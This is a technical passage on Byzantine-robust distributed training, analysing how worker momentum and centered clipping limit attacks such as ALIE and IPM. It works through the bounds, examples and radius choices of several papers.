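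A particular rule can also do much worse than the lower bound. When 5 of 25 workers run ALIE with z = 0.25, they shift the median by about 0.25σ in each round. With σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, as in the proof's example, a one-parameter model would then settle at an excess loss of about 0.31, more than seven times the example's lower bound of 0.042 for any permutation-invariant rule.

The condition on δn further limits the theorem, because it requires about 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 rounds. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used 25 workers, of which 5 or 11 were Byzantine. With 5, the condition holds for only one round, and with 11, for only five, so the theorem doesn't formally cover these experiments. The paper's claim that the error persists "even after infinite time" also goes further than the theorem, because no fixed number of attackers satisfies the condition indefinitely.

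Most of this restriction comes from the proof technique. The same argument works with 2.4 in place of the 4, which lowers the requirement for 10,000 rounds to 25 attackers. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that it can work with even fewer. With 25 workers, 5 attackers and q = δ/6, about three quarters of 10,000-round runs of the all-honest problem have at least one round with more than 5 rare gradients, so the imitation usually fails. Halving q reduces that chance to about 3%, but also halves the floor. With five attackers, a run a million times as long would need a q about ten times smaller. The problem therefore affects small deployments too, although the floor that this argument can prove for them is lower and falls slowly as the run gets longer.

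For a simple rule such as the median, the error in the all-honest problem is permanent. The median gradient is μx unless at least half the workers draw a rare gradient in the same round, so x settles near 0.

### Lowering the noise instead

The floor is proportional to σ², so larger mini-batches lower it without the need to track workers. With batches 64 times as large, the 0.042 in the example would become at most about 0.0007. However, the extra gradients could have been used for more updates instead.

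*On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) examines this trade-off for a fixed total number of gradients. In both its theory and its experiments, the best batch size grows with the fraction of Byzantine workers. Beyond some size, however, accuracy falls because too few updates remain. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that even a batch containing a worker's entire dataset may not remove the noise, because many training pipelines randomly alter each example before use.

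When each worker has a finite dataset, variance reduction can shrink the noise with less computation. A worker corrects its mini-batch gradient with information from earlier passes over its data, and the remaining noise shrinks as x converges. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) combines this idea with robust aggregation in a method called Byz-VR-MARINA. When all workers have identical data, the method's convergence bound has no permanent error.

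Gorbunov and colleagues note that Byzantine workers are easier to filter out when the honest workers' estimates are less noisy, especially if all workers have similar data. This does not contradict Theorem II, which assumes fresh noise of constant variance in every round, because workers in their setting reuse a finite dataset.

Ruan and colleagues have since related the noise floor to the quality of the aggregation rule, as measured by its robustness constant κ. For robust SGD without worker momentum on identical data, they prove that the excess loss is at most of order κσ²/μ after many rounds. They also prove that this bound is tight, using a rule designed to make the largest error that κ permits, always in a harmful direction. The result limits what can be guaranteed from κ alone, whereas Theorem II limits even the best permutation-invariant rule. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, δ is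 0.2, but Krum's κ is at least 1.5. An operator who knows only Krum's κ therefore can't count on a floor as low as the one in Theorem II, although Krum may still do better than the specially designed rule.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of noise without any attackers by training a small network on MNIST with 17 workers. With one image per batch and similar data on every worker, robust rules performed much worse than plain averaging, but adding worker momentum closed most of the gap. With 64 images per batch and very different data on each worker, robust rules performed worse than plain averaging with or without momentum, which made almost no difference. The two settings differ in both batch size and data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of batch size. The effect of momentum with single-image batches is clearer because nothing else changed.

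## First step, averaging each worker's gradients over time

Worker momentum closed most of that gap because it removes much of the noise before the server applies its rule. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the method to work with any rule that meets their definition of robustness, not only centered clipping.

### The training loop with momentum

The operator chooses a learning rate η, a momentum weight β between 0 and 1, and an aggregation rule AGG. Every worker i starts with an average mᵢ of zero. Each round then has five steps:

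1. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient gᵢ(x) on a new mini-batch.
3. It updates its average: mᵢ ← (1 − β)·gᵢ(x) + β·mᵢ.
4. It sends mᵢ to the server. A Byzantine worker may send any vector.
5. The server computes m̂ = AGG(m₁, …, mₙ) and sets x ← x − η·m̂.

Only step 3 is new compared with ordinary robust training. The messages stay the same size, and each worker stores one extra vector with one entry per model parameter.

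The newest gradient has weight α = 1 − β in the average, and a gradient from k rounds ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. Almost two thirds of the total weight falls on the last 1/α rounds, which is 10 rounds when β = 0.9 and 100 when β = 0.99.

Many software libraries use mᵢ ← gᵢ(x) + β·mᵢ instead, which makes every vector 1/(1 − β) times as long. At β = 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 in that form corresponds to 10 in the form above. All workers must use the same form, or their vectors will differ in length by a factor of 100. Any distance threshold in the server's rule must also be scaled to match.

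### How averaging shrinks the spread

Let Dₜ be the expected squared distance between the averages of two honest workers i and j after round t. Step 3 gives

mᵢ,ₜ − mⱼ,ₜ = α(gᵢ − gⱼ) + (1 − α)(mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − mⱼ,ₜ₋₁)

Given everything that happened in earlier rounds, both new gradients have the same expected value, ∇f(x). This is true even if attackers have pushed x off course, because all workers receive the same x. The expected value of gᵢ − gⱼ is therefore zero, and so is that of the cross term that appears when one squares the equation. Since the expected squared distance between the two new gradients is at most 2σ²,

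Dₜ ≤ (1 − α)²·Dₜ₋₁ + 2α²σ²

Lemma 9 of the 2021 paper assumes that each worker's average starts at its first gradient, so D₁ is at most 2σ². The proof replaces (1 − α)² with the larger number 1 − α and adds up the terms over all rounds. The result is a bound on the spread of the honest vectors:

ρ² ≤ 2σ²(α + (1 − α)^(t−1))

The second term comes from the noise in the first gradient and fades as t grows. The first term remains, so the long-run spread is at most 2ασ², compared with 2σ² for raw gradients. The bound on a robust aggregator's squared error, cδρ², shrinks in the same proportion.

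Keeping the exact factor (1 − α)² gives a long-run spread of 2σ²·α/(2 − α), about half the lemma's value. In a one-parameter model, each honest average then has a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)). Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation as much as making mini-batches 19 times as large, and β = 0.99 as much as making them 199 times as large, without computing any extra gradients.

The proof has a small gap. The paper's definition of a robust aggregator assumes that the honest vectors are independent, but the averages are not strictly independent, because each worker's gradients depend on x, which depends on everyone's earlier gradients. The gap does not matter for an (f, κ)-robust rule, because its guarantee holds for every possible set of vectors.

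Averaging also helps rules that fail even without attackers. In the all-honest problem from the proof of Theorem II, the median left the model at 0 instead of 1.83 because it ignored the rare low gradients. With β = 0.99, every worker's average includes its share of those gradients, and the median of the averages brings the model to about 1.8.

### Less room for bias, but no detection

Suppose a Byzantine worker follows the protocol except that it adds a fixed bias of 0.25σ to each of its gradients. Because the bias is constant, it stays at 0.25σ in the running average the worker sends, while the honest noise shrinks. At β = 0.99, the bias relative to the noise rises from 0.25 to 3.5 honest standard deviations, which would stand out in a single round.

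Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that time-coupled perturbations become "easy to detect". *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), which covers federated training where only some workers take part in each round, also states that robust rules can then "reliably distinguish honest updates".

These statements hold only if the attacker keeps the old bias. An ALIE attacker scales its shift to the spread of the vectors that honest workers send, and its multiplier z is still 0.25 for 5 attackers among 25 workers. Relative to that spread, the attacker's vectors are therefore as close to the mean as they were without momentum.

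However, the attack does much less damage. The table uses the same one-parameter example as before, with σ = 1, μ = 0.1 and the median as the server's rule.

| β | Honest standard deviation | Fixed bias of 0.25, in honest standard deviations | Rescaled ALIE shift | Excess loss from the rescaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.1 | 0.057 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 3.5 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |

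Momentum even makes a rescaled attacker harder to identify from long records. Without momentum, an honest worker's average deviation fell to the attacker's level after 16 rounds. With β = 0.99, this takes about 3,200 rounds, because the attacker's bias is only a fourteenth as large while honest deviations cancel no faster than before. They cancel no faster because the running averages add up to nearly the same total as the raw gradients over such a long period.

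The paper's other description, that attackers have "very little lee-way", is therefore more accurate than the claim about detection. A fixed β also leaves a fixed amount of bias, however long training lasts. For the bias to vanish in the limit, α must be smaller for longer runs, and the paper's convergence theorem sets α this way.

### What momentum costs

A running average includes gradients computed at earlier values of x. Their average age is (1 − α)/α rounds, or 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues say this lowers variance but raises bias, since the downhill direction from an old gradient may no longer be downhill at the current x.

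A small learning rate η keeps this error small. Let M be the length of the longest recent aggregate m̂. In k rounds the model moves at most kηM, so by smoothness a gradient that is k rounds old differs from the current one by at most LkηM. The sum of these differences, weighted by their shares in the average, is at most LηM(1 − α)/α. The paper's convergence proof requires η to be at most α/(8L), which keeps the error below M/8. A higher β therefore requires a smaller learning rate, at most 1/(800L) at β = 0.99 compared with 1/(80L) at β = 0.9.

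The average also needs time to settle, so it does not give full protection in the early rounds with either of two starting points. If it starts at the first gradient, as in Lemma 9, the noise in that gradient fades slowly. By the exact recursion, the spread takes about 260 rounds to fall to twice its long-run value at β = 0.99, and about 15 rounds at β = 0.9. The published algorithm starts at zero instead. At β = 0.99, its first vectors are just 1% as long as the gradient, and they reach about 63% of their full length after 100 rounds. The noise is also small at first, but in round one it is as large relative to the gradient as it would be without momentum.

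Momentum also prolongs the effect of a temporary fault. If a hardware error produces one gradient that is 1,000σ off, a worker without momentum sends one bad vector. With momentum at β = 0.99, the worker's average is off by 10σ in that round, and the error takes about 490 more rounds to shrink to the level of ordinary noise. Until then, the operator should count this worker towards the Byzantine fraction δ. Limiting the length of each gradient before it enters the average would reduce the problem.

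Because of this persistence, the server's protection depends on each honest worker keeping its identity and an unbroken running average. An attacker who controls a machine for one round can overwrite its stored average, and 37% of the planted vector remains 100 rounds later, even if the machine behaves honestly from then on. An honest device that loses its stored average must go through the settling period again, after the other workers' averages have settled.

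### The variance-norm ratio

Moving momentum to the workers was not only Karimireddy and colleagues' idea. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, proposed it independently and justified it with a different quantity. The older guarantees for Krum, the median and Bulyan require the noise to be small compared with the true gradient. They measure this with the variance-norm ratio

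r = σ²/‖∇f(x)‖²

For the median, r must be below 1/(n − f), which is one twentieth for 5 attackers among 25 workers.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the library form of momentum, which adds up gradients without the factor 1 − β. If the true gradient stays constant, the squared length of its sum grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − β)². The noise partly cancels, so its variance grows by a factor of only 1/(1 − β²). The ratio r therefore falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.9 and 199 at β = 0.99. The spread calculation gives the same factors, but here the variance itself increases.

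The benefit depends on how straight the model's path is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the "straightness" at round t as

sₜ = 2·Σ βᵗ⁻ᵘ ⟨∇f(xₜ), ∇f(xᵤ)⟩, summed over all earlier rounds u

The value of sₜ is positive when the current gradient points in broadly the same direction as recent ones, and negative when it points broadly the opposite way. If successive gradients were at right angles, momentum would leave r unchanged. If the gradient reversed in every round, momentum at β = 0.9 would eventually make r 19 times larger. In the paper's experiments, sₜ was positive and rose for about a dozen steps, then oscillated between positive and negative values.

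They recommend setting β as high and η as low as possible without harming training when there are no attackers. A lower learning rate keeps successive gradients similar, for the same reason that it limits the error from old gradients. They also note that the IPM attack slows the model down by opposing the gradient, which makes the path straighter and can improve robustness in the next few steps.

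### What El-Mhamdi and colleagues found

The experiments compared worker momentum with server momentum on MNIST, with 51 workers and β = 0.9, and on CIFAR-10, with 25 workers and β = 0.99. Roughly a quarter or a half of the workers were Byzantine, and they ran either ALIE with z = 1.5 or IPM with ε = 0.1. The experiments covered every combination of these tasks, attacks and numbers of attackers with two learning rates and three aggregation rules, except that Bulyan cannot run when nearly half the workers are Byzantine. Including baselines without attackers, there were 88 settings, each repeated with five random seeds, for 440 runs.

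Worker momentum improved the highest accuracy in every kind of setting except one, where Krum faced IPM and nearly half the workers were Byzantine. The reported gains range from 5% on MNIST to 50% on CIFAR-10 with the median. On MNIST with 12 attackers among 51 workers, ALIE reduced the highest accuracy by 15% under server momentum, but by only 1% under worker momentum with Bulyan.

The theory of the variance-norm ratio does not explain these gains well. Half of the 400 runs under attack used worker momentum, yet in 394 of the 400 the ratio was never low enough for Krum's guarantee. In the other six, the condition for one of the rules held for at most 4 of 3,000 steps. The ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high. The gains more likely come from the attack getting weaker as the noise in honest workers' gradients shrinks, whether or not the ratio reaches the required level.

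Karimireddy and colleagues describe this work as an empirical observation without theoretical guarantees. It does include a proof of when momentum lowers the ratio, but no convergence theorem for the complete method.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), the conference version, extended the tests to six defences and 736 settings, for a total of 3,680 runs. Whenever an attack reduced the highest accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum recovered some of the loss, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%.

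### Keeping the average at the server instead

With plain averaging, momentum gives the same result whether the workers or the server compute it, because the average of the workers' running averages equals the running average of their averages. With the median or Krum, the two results can differ. At z = 0.25, ALIE shifts the median by 0.25σ. Server momentum, which remains subject to Theorem II, does not reduce this shift, but worker momentum at β = 0.99 reduces it to 0.018σ.

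Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, nevertheless argue for keeping momentum on the server. Their method applies Nesterov's momentum, a variant that gives extra weight to the newest gradient, to the output of a robust aggregation rule. The workers store nothing between rounds, which suits small devices that take part only occasionally. Xu and colleagues report faster convergence and higher accuracy than existing methods in most of their tests, but acknowledge that the method is only as resilient as the rule it uses.

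Their convergence proof avoids the problem of accumulating bias by assuming that the expected inner product of the rule's output with the true gradient is at least (1 − sin γ)‖∇f(x)‖², for some fixed angle γ below 90 degrees. If attackers add a constant bias b that opposes the gradient, this condition fails once the gradient is shorter than ‖b‖/sin γ. A persistent attack can therefore stop progress near a minimum, where the proof no longer applies.

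Xu and colleagues also object that worker averages drift apart when workers have different data. Averaging a constant difference over time leaves it unchanged, so momentum does not remove it. Momentum does not enlarge it either, as long as the difference between the workers' true gradients is bounded. Since momentum reduces the noise but not the differences caused by the data, those differences eventually determine how much influence an attacker can have.

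However, guarantees for worker momentum no longer require workers to have identical data. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) proves convergence for workers with different data, up to an error that depends on how much the data differ. It combines worker momentum with Muon, an optimiser that turns the aggregated momentum of each weight matrix into an approximately orthogonal matrix before taking a step.

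Their analysis measures the rule's error by its expected length instead of its expected square. Under this measure, the factor multiplying the spread can be one half or more in the worst case, even with few attackers, so reducing the spread is especially important. In tests that included a language model with 38 million parameters, Muon performed better under attack than ordinary and normalised SGD. These tests compare optimisers, so they do not show how much of the robustness comes from worker momentum.

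### Reducing the noise further

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) gives a more direct measurement by tracking the variance of the honest workers' messages during training. The tests used 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and the server aggregated messages with the geometric median. The paper's method, Byz-DM21, applies momentum twice and uses no explicit variance reduction. Even so, its honest workers' messages had about as little variance as those in Byz-VR-MARINA. Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated considerably under attack.

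For uncompressed gradients, double momentum, which takes a running average of a running average, offers little by itself. With β = 0.9 in both stages, the second average halves the honest variance but doubles the average age of the gradients from 9 rounds to 18. A single average with β ≈ 0.947 has the same average age and nearly the same variance. Any larger advantage would have to come from other parts of the method, such as how double momentum interacts with compressed messages.

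Larger mini-batches reduce noise without making the gradients older. *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2024), the published version of the batch-size study described earlier, reports that existing methods with worker momentum still lose considerable accuracy under attack, and therefore combines worker momentum with larger batches. With batches B times as large, the long-run spread falls to 2σ²α/(B(2 − α)), so using β = 0.9 and batches ten times as large reduces it by a factor of 190. This is nearly the reduction from β = 0.99 alone, with gradients that are on average 9 rounds old instead of 99, but every round takes ten times as many gradient computations.

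## Second step, clipping updates around the previous aggregate

Worker momentum brings the honest workers' running averages closer together, but the server still has to combine them with whatever the attackers send. Karimireddy and colleagues did not use the median for this step because their convergence theorem covers only rules that meet their definition of robustness, and median-type rules can miss the true mean even when every worker is honest.

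### Why not take a median

The earlier example of honest workers who send +1 or −1 already violates the definition. Theorem I of the 2021 paper generalises the example. On some simple convex problems with bounded noise, ordinary distributed SGD converges, but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum almost surely do not reach the optimum. This holds for any number of workers, even with no attackers.

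The median can also differ from the mean when the noise has only one peak. Another example in the paper uses values with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which peaks at 1 and has a long tail to the right. The mean is 1.5 and the median is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Adding workers doesn't remove this error of 0.24, because it brings the median of their values closer to 1.26. Clipping has a much smaller error of about 0.04 if the server starts from 1.5 and clips at a distance of 2, because it lowers only the values above 3.5.

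Karimireddy and colleagues produced the same failure on MNIST by making each class of digit half as common as the one before. They shuffled the images, divided them among 16 honest workers and used one image per mini-batch. Gradients from images of the same class resemble each other, so the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum kept following the two most common classes and ignored the other eight. Accuracy stopped at 75%, the combined share of those two classes. The test images had the same imbalance, so accuracy was higher than it would have been on a balanced test set, where a model that classified only two of the ten digits correctly would score about 20%.

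Centered clipping and the trimmed mean had no such ceiling. This shows that rare gradients affect the output of both rules, but it is no evidence that the rules resist attackers, since rare gradients also affect a plain average. The paper's trimmed mean drops the δn largest and δn smallest values, so when δ = 0 it drops none and equals the plain average.

Momentum weakens the case against the median. All three examples use single noisy gradients, and the median does much better on gradients averaged over many rounds, as in the all-honest problem from Theorem II. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that median-type rules may suffice for standard image tasks with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian, but they advise caution with small batches, imbalanced datasets and language tasks.

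Even with momentum, the median passes on an ALIE shift in full. Clipping reduces the shift to f/n of its size, as plain averaging does, if the clipping radius is wide enough to leave the honest vectors and the ALIE vectors unchanged. With 5 attackers among 25 workers and β = 0.99, the excess loss in the earlier one-parameter example falls from 0.0016 to about 0.00006. An attacker who knows that the server clips can do more damage than ALIE, but only up to a limit that depends on the radius.

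### The clipping rule

The server needs a centre v and a radius τ. For each received vector mᵢ, it takes the difference from the centre and shortens it to length τ if it is longer. It then adds the average of these differences to the centre:

cᵢ = (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

v ← v + (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n

The server can repeat both lines with the new v. By default it performs them once per round, using the previous round's aggregate as the centre. Clipping shortens a difference without changing its direction. Each worker moves the result by at most τ/n, however long its vector is, so the Byzantine workers together move it by at most δτ.

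Suppose five workers send 1, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and −10, and the last one is Byzantine. The honest mean is 0.975 and the plain average is −1.22. With centre 0 and τ = 2, the server keeps the four honest values and clips −10 to −2, so the first step gives (1 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 2)/5 = 0.38. The second step uses 0.38 as the centre. The honest differences from it are 0.62, 0.42, 0.82 and 0.52, and the server again clips the Byzantine difference to −2. The five differences average 0.076, so the second step gives 0.38 + 0.076 = 0.456.

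With τ = 0.5, the server clips all five values in the first step, which gives (4 × 0.5 − 0.5)/5 = 0.3. The table continues both calculations and adds an even smaller radius.

| Position after | τ = 2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 2 steps | 0.456 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 3 steps | 0.471 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Many steps (limit) | 0.475 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Error of the limit | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

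At the limit, the honest workers' pull towards their mean balances the attacker's pull of τ. If the server no longer clips any honest value there, the remaining error is τf/(n − f), or τ/4 in this example. A smaller radius therefore gives a more accurate limit, but the server needs more steps to reach it. With τ = 0.1, it moves 0.06 per step and needs 14 steps to pass 0.8.

Since the default is one step per round, a radius that is too small limits how fast the aggregate can change. If the honest gradient reversed from +1 to −1, a server with τ = 0.1 would take about 20 rounds to follow, even without attackers, and would move the model in the wrong direction for about the first 10.

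Making the radius smaller also stops reducing the error at some point. At τ = 0.1, the attacker's pull accounts for only 0.025 of the error, and the other 0.05 comes from clipping the honest value 1.2 more heavily than the values below the mean. The limit of 0.9 is the median of the five inputs.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) explain this behaviour in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* by identifying each clipping step with a gradient-descent step on the Huber loss from robust statistics. This loss grows quadratically with distance up to the radius τ and linearly beyond it, so the choice of τ sets a compromise between the average and the geometric median. A server that used a tiny radius and many steps would reintroduce the failures of median-type rules.

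### Why the previous aggregate makes a good centre

If the server starts at 0.9 instead of 0 in the example, one step with τ = 0.5 ends at 0.86, close to the limit of 0.85. The same step from 0 reached only 0.3, so starting from a good centre can make many repetitions of the step unnecessary.

Worker momentum helps to supply a good centre for clipping. From one round to the next, the mean of the honest running averages moves only a fraction α of the way towards the mean of the new gradients, or 1% when β = 0.99. The previous aggregate is therefore nearly as good an estimate of the new honest mean as it was of the old one. The first centre is also a good one, because the server sets it to zero and the workers' first running averages are very close to zero.

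Many training pipelines clip gradients around zero to limit their length. Here, that would need a radius at least as large as the norm of the honest mean. If the centre is instead close to the honest mean, the radius only has to cover the spread of the honest vectors and the centre's distance from that mean.

### Three sources of error

Theorem IV of the 2021 paper concerns n vectors of which a fraction of at most δ ≤ 0.1 is Byzantine. The honest ones are independent draws from one distribution with spread ρ². After l steps from any starting point v₀, the output satisfies

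E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ 3·(9.7δ)^l · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000·δρ²

where x̄ is the honest average. The first part fades as the server repeats the step, and the second has the form cδρ² that the definition of robustness requires.

Karimireddy and colleagues introduce the proof with an easier case, in which no honest vector is longer than ρ. The server can then clip every vector at ρ around zero. This leaves the honest vectors unchanged, and the attackers can move the average by only about δρ. The squared error is δ²ρ², which is better than the definition requires. But the proof's assumptions limit only the average squared distance between honest vectors, so some may lie very far from the others. The server needs a larger clipping radius to keep most of their contribution, and this also lets attackers move the average further.

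For a single step, the proof assumes a centre v whose expected squared distance from μ, the expected value of an honest vector, is at most B². It also assumes that v is independent of the honest vectors. The error then has three parts:

- **Clipping bias.** Shortening the honest vectors that lie far out moves their average towards the centre. The square of this bias is at most (4ρ² + 4B²/3)²/τ².
- **Honest noise.** The average of a finite number of honest vectors differs from μ. Its variance is at most 2ρ²/n, which is at most 2δρ² because δ is at least 1/n once there is an attacker.
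- **Byzantine pull.** After clipping, a Byzantine vector lies within τ of the centre, so its expected squared distance from μ is at most 4τ²/3 + 4B².

The bound on the total squared error adds the clipping bias and the honest noise, each multiplied by 2(1 − δ)², and the Byzantine pull multiplied by 2δ². Widening the radius reduces the clipping bias but increases the Byzantine pull. If B is at most ρ, then up to constants the bias is about ρ²/τ and the attackers shift the aggregate by about δτ. These are equal at τ = ρ/√δ, where each is ρ√δ and the squared error is of order δρ². No rule can improve on this order. The radius should shrink as the share of attackers grows, and with no attackers it should be infinite, which makes the rule plain averaging.

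The paper's formula for the radius is

τ² = 4(1 − δ)(4ρ² + 4B²/3)/(√3·δ)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = B = 1, this gives τ² ≈ 110.9 and τ ≈ 10.5. The formula appears to contain a slip. Setting the clipping bias equal to the radius-dependent part of the Byzantine pull gives a τ² 3/8 as large, or τ ≈ 6.4. The three parts then add up to about 2.6, within the paper's single-step bound of 8δB² + 22δρ² = 3.0. With the printed radius of 10.5, they add up to about 3.8, which exceeds the bound. The order in δ is the same either way.

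### Where the constant 4000 comes from

A bound of 3.0 is of little use when the centre's squared error was already at most 1. The single-step bound improves on such a centre only when 30δ is below 1, so fewer than about 3.3% of workers can be attackers. The full theorem's bound is far looser: at δ = 0.1, it allows a squared error of 400ρ², while a randomly chosen honest vector has an expected squared error of at most ρ². The theorem guarantees a squared error below ρ² only if fewer than one worker in 4,000 is Byzantine.

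Most of this constant comes from how the proof handles a bad starting point. The server splits the workers at random into groups of two thirds and one third. It repeats the clipping step on the larger group to find a centre, then takes one last step on the smaller group. The split makes the centre independent of the vectors in the last step. However, all the attackers may end up in the same group, so the proof must allow for a Byzantine fraction of 1.5δ in the larger group and 3δ in the smaller.

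During the repeated steps, the centre depends on the vectors, so the honest noise is no longer guaranteed to average out, and the proof uses ρ² in place of 2δρ². Each step then turns a squared error of B² into at most 6.45·(1.5δ)·B² + 5ρ². At δ = 0.1, the coefficient of B² is 0.97, so the bound shrinks very slowly and levels off at about 154ρ². The last step multiplies this by 24δ and adds 66δρ², for a total of 3,762δρ², and converting from μ to the honest average x̄ brings it to 4000δρ². At δ = 0.01, the coefficient 3,762 would be about 200.

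The same factor explains why the paper's Corollary V calls for so many repetitions: 100·log(3B²/δρ²), or about 800 if the starting point is 10ρ away and δ = 0.1. In the five-worker example with τ = 2, each step reduced the distance to the limit to a fifth of what it had been.

The ICML slides by Karimireddy and colleagues give a δmax of 0.15 instead of 0.1. This matches the fraction that the proof tolerates within the larger group. Both limits are below the fractions of Byzantine workers in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, which were 20% and 44%.

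Some later work reuses these numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) adapts the theorem to fixed vectors instead of random ones, but keeps the limit of 0.1. Its constant of 8,000 multiplies the squared distance from the mean. For random vectors, this is half the squared distance between two of them, which the original bound uses, so the two bounds agree.

### From the proof to the algorithm

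In practice, people run a one-stage version of the algorithm, which does not split the workers. Karimireddy and colleagues call the two-stage procedure a technicality and expect the one-stage version to have similar guarantees, but they leave analyzing it to future work.

The single-step result doesn't fully cover the default setting either. The noise in fresh gradients would be independent of the previous aggregate. With worker momentum, however, each vector consists mostly of gradients that also went into that aggregate, so the centre and the vectors share much of their noise. The proof's bound on the honest noise therefore doesn't apply as written when the previous aggregate is the centre, even though this choice makes one step work well in practice.

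Shi and colleagues analyse one step without splitting the workers. They assume that the squared distance from the centre to the honest average is at most the honest vectors' average squared deviation from that average. They compare the output directly with the honest average, so they don't need independence to control the honest noise. If an honest vector lies at distance a from the centre, they bound the part that clipping removes by a²/τ.

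The removed part is in fact never more than a²/(4τ), and using this sharper value leads to a simple bound. Let D² be the average squared distance of the honest vectors from the centre, and B the distance of the centre from the honest average. Clipping the honest vectors then moves the output by at most (1 − δ)D²/(4τ), and the attackers move it by at most δ(τ + B). The sum is smallest at

τ = (D/2)·√((1 − δ)/δ)

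where the total error is at most D√(δ(1 − δ)) + δB.

With δ = 0.1, B = 1, and honest vectors whose average squared deviation is 1/2 (which corresponds to ρ = 1), D² is 1.5. The radius is then about 1.8 and the squared error is at most 0.22, compared with 10.5 and 3.0 in the paper. At the paper's radius of τ = 10.5, a tenth of the workers can move the aggregate by 1.05, which is more than the typical distance between two honest vectors.

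The calculation also shows when the server can reuse its output as the next centre. If the current centre satisfies the condition of Shi and colleagues and fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, the output satisfies it too. The output remains a good centre in the next round as long as the honest average moves little and the spread does not suddenly shrink. This argument holds for any set of vectors, so it still applies with momentum. But it assumes that the server knows D, and an attacker would like to keep the server from estimating D correctly.

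The server can also drop distant vectors instead of shortening them. Otsuka and colleagues analyse this rule as the centered truncated mean, which treats any vector farther than R from the centre as if it lay at the centre. If the honest vectors' expected squared distance from the centre is at most V², setting R² = V²/δ gives a squared error of at most 10δV² for every δ below one half. The proof requires the honest vectors to be independent given the centre and radius, so it again does not cover worker momentum with the previous aggregate as the centre.

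A limit on length also leaves direction unrestricted. If a model has a million parameters with equal and independent noise, an honest vector's distance from the mean is about 1,000 times the standard deviation of a single parameter. An attacker can put all of that distance into one parameter. Gaucher and colleagues note that other rules can achieve an error that does not grow with the number of parameters. But according to Karimireddy and colleagues, the computing time of those rules grows with the square of that number, which makes them too slow for large models.

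### The radius depends on what the server doesn't know

Every radius derived so far depends on how far the honest vectors lie from each other or from the centre. The server cannot measure these distances directly without knowing which workers are honest, so Gaucher and colleagues object that nobody can compute the theoretical radius in practice.

Karimireddy and colleagues had already acknowledged in the bucketing paper that centered clipping does not meet the stricter definition given there, because its radius depends on ρ². They call a version that adapts its own radius an "important open question". Simple choices of τ worked well in their experiments, which they call limited. When a suitable radius is hard to find, they suggest using the geometric median with worker momentum and bucketing, which first averages the vectors in small random groups.

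Xu and colleagues give an example in which a fixed radius fails. Suppose 20 honest workers all send 0, five Byzantine workers send 1, and τ is 2. The server clips nothing and returns 0.2, however often it repeats the step. Because the honest vectors are identical, a rule with any finite robustness coefficient κ would have to return exactly 0, so centered clipping with a fixed radius has no finite κ. The example does not contradict Theorem IV, because the radius in that theorem shrinks to zero when ρ and B do. But a radius chosen for noisy vectors lets attackers move the aggregate too far once the honest workers agree more closely.

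Otsuka and colleagues prove that rules of this kind need outside information. They consider any rule that applies the same function F to each vector separately and then averages the results. Suppose all workers but one are honest and send the same vector a, while the last sends a vector y. Because the honest workers agree exactly, a robust rule must return a for every y. When y = a, the rule returns F(a), so F(a) = a. Since a can be any vector, F changes nothing and the rule is plain averaging, which is not robust. The server must therefore either supply outside information, such as a centre and radius, or let the treatment of one vector depend on the others.

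The server can choose the clipping radius τ from a known limit on the length of gradients. If no honest gradient is longer than G, and the server shortens its centre to length G whenever it is longer, every honest vector lies within 2G of the centre. Otsuka and colleagues use τ = 2G to satisfy the assumptions of their convergence theorem. The server then never clips an honest vector, but attackers who make up a fraction δ of the workers can move the output by up to 2δG, even when the honest vectors are almost identical.

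### A radius that tunes itself

Gaucher and colleagues instead compute the radius τ from the received vectors. The operator supplies only f, the largest number of Byzantine workers to allow for. In each step, the server sets τ to the distance from the current centre to the 2f-th farthest vector. It then clips as before, but divides the sum of the clipped differences by n − f instead of n.

At most f of the 2f farthest vectors are Byzantine, so at least f honest vectors lie at or beyond the radius. The Byzantine vectors, once shortened to τ, therefore cannot pull harder than these honest vectors would have pulled at full length. From this, Gaucher and colleagues derive a bound for each step. If d is the squared distance of the centre from the honest average and e is the honest vectors' average squared deviation, then

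d_new ≤ (2f/(n − f))·(d + e)

Repeating the step leads to a squared error of at most 2f/(n − 3f) times e if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. The bound holds for any set of vectors, so it doesn't require independence or splitting the workers.

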